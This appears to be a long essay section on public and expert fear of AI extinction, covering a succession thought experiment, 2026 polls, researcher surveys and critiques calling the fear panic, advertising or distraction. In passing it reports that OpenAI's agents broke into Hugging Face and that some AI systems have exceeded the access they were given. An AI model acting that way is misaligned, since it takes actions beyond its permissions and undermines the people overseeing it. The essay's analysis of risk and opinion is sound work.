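Suppose that over three centuries people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children. Nobody is poor or dies young. People leave their property to machine minds that are conscious, kind and happier than humans ever were. These minds preserve human music and mathematics and add their own. The last human dies very old and in good company.

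It is hard to say who has lost anything. The people who lived got what they chose. The children who were never born lost nothing, at least on the common view that only those who exist at some time can suffer a loss. Some philosophers count missing happy lives as a loss, but they would also have to count the machines' lives as a gain, and there might be far more of those than missing human lives.

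Living people could still lose some of what gives their lives meaning. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many present activities would seem pointless to people who knew humanity would soon die out. Machine successors might reassure a mathematician, who could expect them to finish her proofs, but they would be less reassuring to someone whose hopes rest on grandchildren or on a religion that gives humans a special place.

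Something valuable might also disappear without anyone being worse off. When the children of a language's last speakers all grow up happily speaking another language, no child suffers, but many people regret its loss. The end of the human way of living could be a much greater loss of this kind. People who judge the future only by how much welfare it contains would not count it as a loss.

Two changes to the story affect the answer far more. First, if competition pushed people aside and they had fewer children because they couldn't afford them, those people were wronged, no matter how good their successors were. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future much closer to this than to the peaceful version. Second, the machines might feel nothing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, and compares it to a Disneyland without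 children. Nearly everything of value would then be gone, although from the outside the society might look the same as in the peaceful version.

Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. If people hand over the world to machines that turn out to feel nothing, no conscious being will be left to notice the mistake. Waiting would still let people hand it over later, but any machines that are already conscious would remain property in the meantime.

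## What the public and AI researchers say they fear

Opinion polls show how many people fear losing control of AI or being superseded by it, but they seldom show which argument, if any, persuaded them. American pollsters asked about AI several times in September 2026, just after a series of public warnings. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69 percent had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

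### What Americans said in September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure, with 73 percent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac questioned 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

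Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September about the risk that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought this almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. Seventy percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk.

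CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned that it might take jobs. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for the survey between 16 and 18 September.

Fear of being replaced by AI at work is about as common as fear of losing control of it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks that run day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator* as something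 "people relate to".

### Why the numbers differ

Both the Quinnipiac and the Politico questions concern the end of humanity, and the pollsters asked them less than two weeks apart.

| | Quinnipiac | Politico |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question | How concerned people are that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity |
| Strongest answer | Very concerned: 38% | Almost certain: 17% |
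| Second | Somewhat concerned: 35% | Significant risk: 20% |
| Third | Not so concerned: 14% | Moderate risk: 26% |
| Weakest | Not concerned at all: 11% | Very small risk or none: 22% |

Suppose a woman believes there is a 5 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity. She would never board an aeroplane with those odds, so she tells Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. She tells Public First that the risk is moderate, or perhaps very small. If a third pollster asks whether AI is likely to destroy humanity, she says no. Her answers are honest and consistent, but a newspaper could describe her as terrified after the first poll and sceptical after the third. The 73 percent figure is the share of people who feel concerned, not the share who expect a catastrophe or the probability of one.

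Many people don't answer as carefully as she does. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 percent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles. Anyone who thinks extinction is likely should also call the risk at least significant, but only 37 percent gave that answer in the Politico poll eleven months later, after much worse news. The samples differ, and "somewhat likely" is a mild phrase, but the mismatch suggests that many respondents use these scales to express unease, without a particular probability in mind.

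Poll results also depend heavily on whether the question mentions the fear. When Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked Americans in 2020 what first came to mind about AI, only about 3 percent mentioned it taking over or ending the world. The share is probably higher now that chatbots are popular, but a pollster who names extinction in the question will still find more people worried about it than one who asks what comes to mind. Some people also have no settled view. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, 11 percent thought the effect was positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer.

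Questions about what to do vary even more.

| What people had to judge | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of AI development | AP-NORC | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Slowing AI development down | Reuters/Ipsos | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Pausing AI development or carrying on | Politico | Pause 48%, carry on 31% |
| What American AI companies should do | Quinnipiac | Slow down 47%, stop until their safety can be evaluated 30% |
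| Companies building superintelligent AI | Bryson Gillette | Oppose 58% |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 77 percent of respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, compared with 55 percent who welcomed a slowdown in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where nearly a third took neither side. Quinnipiac offered stopping as a separate answer, while the Reuters/Ipsos poll counted people who wanted a complete stop as supporters of slowing down, the closest answer available. Combining remedies in one answer raises the total further. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey from the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, in which 83 percent supported "regulating or slowing" AI. That answer covers both people who only want labels on fake videos and people who want research to end.

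The last row of the table is the only one about superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs and communications firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and published the results itself. According to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, the survey defined superintelligence as AI that outdoes people at almost every task, among them doing science, planning strategy and persuading others. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. A larger share opposed building it than supported a pause in the Politico poll, perhaps because people distinguish superintelligence from the AI they know, and because it is easier to oppose a technology that doesn't exist than to give up one they already use.

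### Has the fear grown?

In a YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute in early September 2023, 63 percent of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox. The Bryson Gillette figure of 58 percent three years later does not show that opposition has fallen, because that question was about companies rather than the purpose of regulation.

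Quinnipiac's own polls are no easier to compare. In May 2023 it asked 1,819 adults whether AI would threaten humanity or help it. Fifty-four percent chose "threaten" and 31 percent chose "help," according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). The rise from 54 to 73 percent may not show that fear grew, because someone who expects AI to help humanity overall can still be somewhat concerned about human survival. The woman in the example above might have chosen "help" in 2023 and "very concerned" in 2026 without changing her mind.

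Polls that repeated the same question found much less change. The share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 percent in September 2026, little changed from Quinnipiac's poll in March, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in between. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, but random error in a poll of that size is nearly 3 points either way, so the rise could be chance. Neither question mentions survival, however, and a break-in at a company most people had never heard of wouldn't necessarily change what they expect from AI in their daily lives.

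### Other countries

Most of the research comes from rich Western countries, and the United States is among the more worried countries. In a 25-country survey that the Pew Research Center published in October 2025, 50 percent of adults in the United States and 16 percent in South Korea felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. The median across the countries was 34 percent. The survey asked about AI in daily life, so it doesn't show how many South Koreans fear that AI will cause human extinction.

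*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes from 2011 to 2025. About 28 percent of the studies covered the United States, while Germany, the United Kingdom and China had between 8 and 10 percent each. Attitudes depended heavily on what AI was used for. People tended to support it where it seemed to add to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and to distrust it where it seemed to replace human judgement or threaten civil liberties, as in surveillance. Trust in the institution using the AI also mattered. For example, a patient may accept a diagnostic program because she trusts the hospital. The reviewers were surprised to find almost no empirical studies of attitudes to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). Claims that "the world" fears superintelligence therefore rest on very little evidence from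 outside the United States.

### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before most of the events that alarmed the public. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business press article, describes them in detail. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10 percent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

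The most quoted question concerns the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median was 10 percent. A few high answers can produce a gap this large. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 15, 25, 40 and 75 percent, the median, or midpoint of the ordered answers, would be 10 and the mean would be 18.3. If the highest answer were 15 instead of 75, the mean would fall to 12.3 and the median would still be 10. The median therefore shows what a typical researcher thinks but not how worried the most pessimistic minority is, and the mean gives that minority more weight.

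*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for 2023. By the latest round, the median had doubled, while the mean had risen by about 2 points. The median moves in jumps if many researchers answer in round numbers, such as 5 or 10. With three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of researchers in the latest round gave a probability of at least 10 percent, so the median would have dropped below 10 if a few in a hundred had answered 5 instead.

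Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply. If researchers who put the risk at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to reply as the others, about 34 percent of everyone contacted would still hold that view, compared with 51 percent of those who replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the leader of the surveys argues that a large bias is unlikely. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95 percent of those who started that survey finished it, and researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else. These checks are reassuring, but they come from the person who ran the survey and from a round with a 15 percent response rate.

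Wording affects experts too. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that in the 2023 round, the share of researchers who saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question. Forecasts of progress are even more sensitive to wording. In the latest round, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. Because occupations consist of tasks, the 56-year gap makes it hard to take either date literally.

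Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions were written from the perspective of "AI-doomer" thinking about existential risk, and that this framing promotes the idea of a threat. Part of his complaint is supported by a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. That survey had a response rate of 4 percent, and its result is compatible with the 2023 survey's, because a researcher can put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 percent and still be more concerned about something else.

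Researchers are more often concerned about human misuse, even when the list of risks they are shown includes the worst cases. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 percent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The order is the same as in the Quinnipiac poll. Experts differ from the public mainly in their hopes. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56 percent of American AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. Researchers can think a good outcome is most likely and still give the worst one a 10 percent chance.

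AI Impacts also found researchers split almost evenly over how fast AI should develop. Asked which global pace would make them most optimistic, 34 percent chose a faster one, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Opinion may well have shifted in two eventful years, but slowing or stopping frontier AI is also a different proposal from slowing AI as a whole.

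For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. This difference matters for the AI Impacts survey, which probably has too few company researchers because their employers now publish less.

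For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changes. The threshold for "catastrophic" was far below extinction. It was, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

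### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument for 35 minutes with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys with answers that could be matched.

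The main question came from AI Impacts, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven ranges. The median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range before the talk and the 60 to 80 percent range afterwards. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

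| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as one would expect if they were hearing the argument for the first time. The ten experts are too few to support a conclusion, and the 20 percent of them who lowered their estimate were only two people.

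We can learn little about the public from this audience, because people who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are unusual. Kestin and Soares compare how different groups responded to the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed in a YouGov poll that the AI Policy Institute commissioned. In 2024, only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. The wording was the same each time, so the differences come from who answered and when.

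The change during the evening is more informative than the starting level, but it has limits too. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to agree, even when answering anonymously. Nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted until the following week. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper.

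### Whether people reject AI as a category

The two tests of stigma that concern attitudes are whether people reject a whole category and whether their judgement resists evidence. By the first test, AI in general does not look stigmatized. Unlike the shoppers who shunned apples in 1989, people judge AI by how it is used, accepting it in a clinic and distrusting it in a surveillance camera. In the Yahoo News survey, 53 percent thought AI likely to destroy humanity, yet 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

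CBS found that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which also suggests that they don't regard AI as tainted, since people who did would probably want it stopped. Even the 30 percent who told Quinnipiac that companies should stop wanted them to do so only until safety could be evaluated, which leaves room for approval later. Some people in the CBS poll may have chosen "slow down" because they had no firm view and the middle answer sounded reasonable.

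It also concerns AI development as a whole, which includes tools that people already use. Superintelligence may be different. A majority in the Bryson Gillette poll opposed building it, but that answer doesn't show whether they see it as tainted or as too risky. None of these polls included a better question, which is whether people would accept a superintelligence that independent inspectors had found safe. Someone who worries about control might say yes, while someone who thinks a machine should never stand above humans would still say no.

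### Whether opinions move with evidence

AI researchers have moved their forecasts earlier as the technology improved. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 a year later and 2042 in the latest round. The biggest change came in the year chatbots became widely known. These revisions are hard to reconcile with a fixed aversion to AI, though the new dates could still be wrong.

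There is less evidence about the public, and nearly all of it concerns how people respond to alarming information. The Harvard newcomers became more worried after hearing an argument that they should worry, and so did people who read expert warnings in the 2026 experiment on humanlike language. But the sign of a stigma is that people ignore good news. A proper test would be to give worried people sound evidence that a danger was smaller than they had thought and see whether their fear declined.

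The source of the good news would matter a great deal. Seventy-four percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If they ignored a reassuring report from one of those companies, the reason might be ordinary suspicion of a seller rather than stigma. But 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so most people seem to think somebody could give them reason to worry less.

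## The charge that the fear is panic or advertising

Many critics call the fear of superintelligence a moral panic, an advertisement for the AI companies, or a distraction from harm that AI already does, without discussing whether the fear is correct. All three charges concern where the fear comes from or what effects it has, so a person could accept them all without examining any premise of the arguments about AI escaping control and superseding humanity.

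### A moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the mods and rockers, two youth groups who scuffled at English seaside resorts in 1964. The damage at Clacton over the Easter weekend came to about £500, but newspapers wrote of a day of terror and politicians called for tougher laws. In 1994, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five criteria for a moral panic, which Cohen used in a later edition of his book. People are concerned about a threat, they are hostile to a group they hold responsible (the "folk devils"), they widely agree that something must be done, their reaction is out of proportion, and the alarm begins and ends suddenly.

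The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, called the fear of AI a moral panic in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023). He argues that new technologies regularly set off panics and that this one is irrational, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it cannot want anything. He divides those who spread the alarm into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The names come from Prohibition in the United States, which Baptists supported because they sincerely thought alcohol was evil and bootleggers profited from by selling it illegally. Andreessen's bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that new competitors could not afford to follow. He also complains that people who predict extinction offer no testable hypothesis.

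The last complaint has some merit, since a machine that behaved well until nobody could stop it would look safe right up to the disaster. But people who fear loss of control do make predictions about weaker systems, for example that they will exceed the access they have been given, and some systems have done so. Andreessen's claim that code cannot want anything is one side of an old dispute over whether a goal requires a mind, and calling the other side panicked does not settle it.

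Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, make the case in more detail. They trace the alarm to early 2023, when a *New York Times* columnist described his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The open letters on AI risk followed that spring, and in June *Time* promoted its cover story with the words "The end of humanity". They blame competition between news outlets, each of which needed a more outlandish headline than the last. They also list signs of a technopanic in a piece of writing:

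- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated references to dystopian films, together with sympathy for violence or uprisings against technology
- calls for sweeping controls, such as surveillance of research or military action
- silence about what such measures would cost

Their examples include Yudkowsky's 2023 essay in *Time*, which asked governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and an article by Michael Cuenco that called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war on thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. These proposals are extreme, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are right that their supporters should weigh the downsides. But the signs describe how someone writes, so they don't show whether the writer is right. Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and if he were right, an airstrike on an empty building would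 do little harm by comparison.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues define a technopanic as an "intense" public, political and academic response to a technology. An intense response can still be justified, and they accept that the label does not make the technology harmless. Cohen's stricter concept requires the reaction to be out of proportion, so it is the better one to test.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

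Hostility fits less well. The mods and rockers were teenagers who had little chance to answer back. The folk devils in the AI case would be either a machine that nobody has built or the heads of some of the world's richest companies, whom most Americans distrust. Several of those executives helped raise the alarm themselves by signing the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts were almost evenly split over its pace.

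News coverage has been volatile, with peaks in the spring of 2023 and in September 2026, but pollsters who repeated a question found little change in opinions.

Proportion is the hardest criterion to apply. Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested looking for attention that rises when the danger has not. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball points out that the warnings of September 2026 began with the resignation of a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, who told the public only what Bostrom and others had been saying for years. That seems to fit the test, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face just two months earlier, which gave people a new reason to listen to an old warning. Cohen could compare the headlines of 1964 with a £500 bill for damage. Nobody has a comparable figure for superintelligence, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent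 would find the public's reaction far too calm.

Critics who call the fear a moral panic first have to show that the danger is small. If they can, they have already refuted the fear, and calling it a moral panic adds only an explanation of why so many people were wrong.

### A form of advertising

According to this charge, AI companies spread the fear because they gain from it. A company that warns its product might end the world is also telling people how powerful the product is. Investors pay more for a powerful product, and governments seek advice from the people who understand it. Complaints about biased software or bad working conditions also seem minor next to extinction.

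James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the argument in full in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He observes that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are building the systems they warn about. In his view, the story makes executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI look like reluctant guardians who need huge investments and little regulation. It also, he says, excuses companies that lack steady profits, because normal business measures hardly matter to anyone building "humanity's last invention". Each company can justify its own haste by pointing to a less careful rival. He adds that since the 1950s forecasters have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to attract money but too far off for them to be held to account.

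O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The board doubted that Altman had been candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire them. Altman returned and most of the board resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that everyone involved cared more about profit than about saving humanity. The episode shows that investors and employees could overrule a board whose duty was to humanity. But people who sincerely fear a technology may still want their own side to build it first, so the episode doesn't show that anyone was lying about the danger.

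Ball thinks the AI industry imposed the story on the public and set the terms of the debate. He complains that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's claims came from, because they assumed the people who make a technology know it best. His criticism is fair, because engineers who train language models know a lot about training them, but no one has experience of a superintelligence taking over.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases in September 2024 for articles on AI and existential risk, found 188, and kept 81 peer-reviewed ones. Almost none of these discussed what a runaway AI would require in chips, investment, energy or political support. Many gave probabilities and dates, which in their view make guesses look precise. They also say that powerful companies "hype up the AGI narrative" (artificial general intelligence) to increase their own value. Their review could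 not test that claim, because it covered academic papers and not company accounts or executives' emails. They name Andreessen among the influential figures who bring alarmist claims into science, although he is one of the best-known opponents of the alarm.

His case weakens the advertising charge because he invests in AI yet attacks the fear. If the industry profited from the fear, few of its investors should want to attack it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) instead expects people whose salaries and shares depend on AI to deny its dangers, as tobacco companies denied that cigarettes cause cancer. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that executives have usually played down the risks of their products. They cite a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used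 restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators.

A company may want both to convince investors that its future models will be immensely powerful and to assure customers that its present ones are safe. But if critics can explain both a warning and a denial by the same commercial interest, they can't use that interest to decide which statement to believe.

The fear also predates the AI industry, which at most amplified it. Butler, Wiener and Good wrote about machines that escape control or replace people long before there were AI companies to promote, and O'Sullivan himself traces the idea back to the 1950s.

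### Warnings that cost something

If warnings are advertisements, people should give fewer of them when doing so loses them money. Coxon's resignation is a partial test of this. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive their shares after six. He therefore left with none. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in posts viewed more than 125 million times.

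But he had kept shares from his earlier job at OpenAI, as NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports. If talk of extinction raises the value of AI companies, his posts could have made him richer. He was more likely acting against his interests, since he accused OpenAI by name and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. Attention can also be a reward, though few people would give up Anthropic shares for it.

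He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what they would do as the race intensified. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he told CNN that present models carry no risk of extinction. He disclosed no hidden misconduct, so his warning is mostly a forecast by someone close to the work.

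He also described what he had heard from colleagues. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". If so, they are playing down their fear in public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were advertising. The public has only Coxon's word for these conversations, but Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that he and others there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger still worked for the company, so he gave up less by speaking than Coxon did, but he also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe, which few advertisers would admit about their product.

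A share prospectus provides a different kind of evidence. When a company such as Anthropic offers shares to the public in the United States, it has to list the main risks to investors, who can sue if it leaves out something important. Lawyers therefore tend to include even remote dangers. Microsoft has told investors since 2018 that flawed AI could damage its reputation. Listing catastrophic AI as a risk is poor advertising, but it does not prove that the executives are worried about it. It would be more revealing if a company warned the public about extinction but left that risk out of its prospectus.

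Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence that he believes what he says, but sincere people can be wrong, and some have given up their savings for false prophecies.

### What a motive can prove

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. A dentist who tells a patient she needs a filling earns money from it, but the patient may still have a cavity. The dentist's profit gives her a reason to get a second opinion or look at the X-ray, but not to conclude that the tooth is healthy.

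A calculation shows how much a motive should count. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and an engineer tells him it is. If it were dangerous, engineers like her would say so 80 percent of the time.

| How often she would say so if it were safe | His estimate after hearing her |
|---|---|
| 20% (no interest in saying it) | 31% |
| 60% (her employer profits from the warning) | 13% |
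| 80% (she would say it in any case) | 10% |

The more a speaker gains from warning about AI, the less a listener learns from her warning. But her interest alone gives him no reason to lower his estimate of the danger below the 10 percent he started with. For that, he would need evidence that the technology is safe.

A speaker's motive matters most when the listener has no other reason to believe the claim. If she gives an argument that he can check, he doesn't need to trust her. O'Sullivan's and Ball's criticisms are therefore more damaging to claims such as "the people building it say so" than to Carlsmith's six premises, which anyone can dispute. The criticisms also bear on survey results, since many of the researchers who estimate the risk work in the field.

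Self-interest is also a reason to discount what the critics say. Andreessen profits from AI and would lose money if governments restricted it. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

### A distraction from present harms

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". These critics worry about harms such as biased software, false information, loss of privacy and surveillance at work. In an interview for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one arts and humanities scholar said that Bostrom's and Tegmark's vivid stories make superintelligence easy to discuss, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest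 risk.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the charge as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. If both premises are true, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

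They find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives are influential in most industries because they have money. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on fake images and other present harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the charge were true. They also doubt the second premise, since requiring companies to test their models might reduce both kinds of harm, though they concede that some trade-offs are real.

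Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through Prolific and balanced for gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part in more than one experiment.

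Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Three of the four groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. All participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

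The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
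|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
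| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven ratings did. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such fall. In the first experiment, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, perhaps because bad news about AI makes people think worse of it in general.

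Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both about equally, which is strange because existential harms could end humanity. Some people probably rated every serious harm highly, so the impact scale may be too crude to detect a small distraction from immediate harms.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, because participants answered soon after reading. More importantly, participants rated each risk separately, so they could give both extinction and misinformation a 9. A parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill has to choose between risks, and so does an editor with one front page. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people in the first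 two experiments to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but their article gives detailed results only for the ratings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

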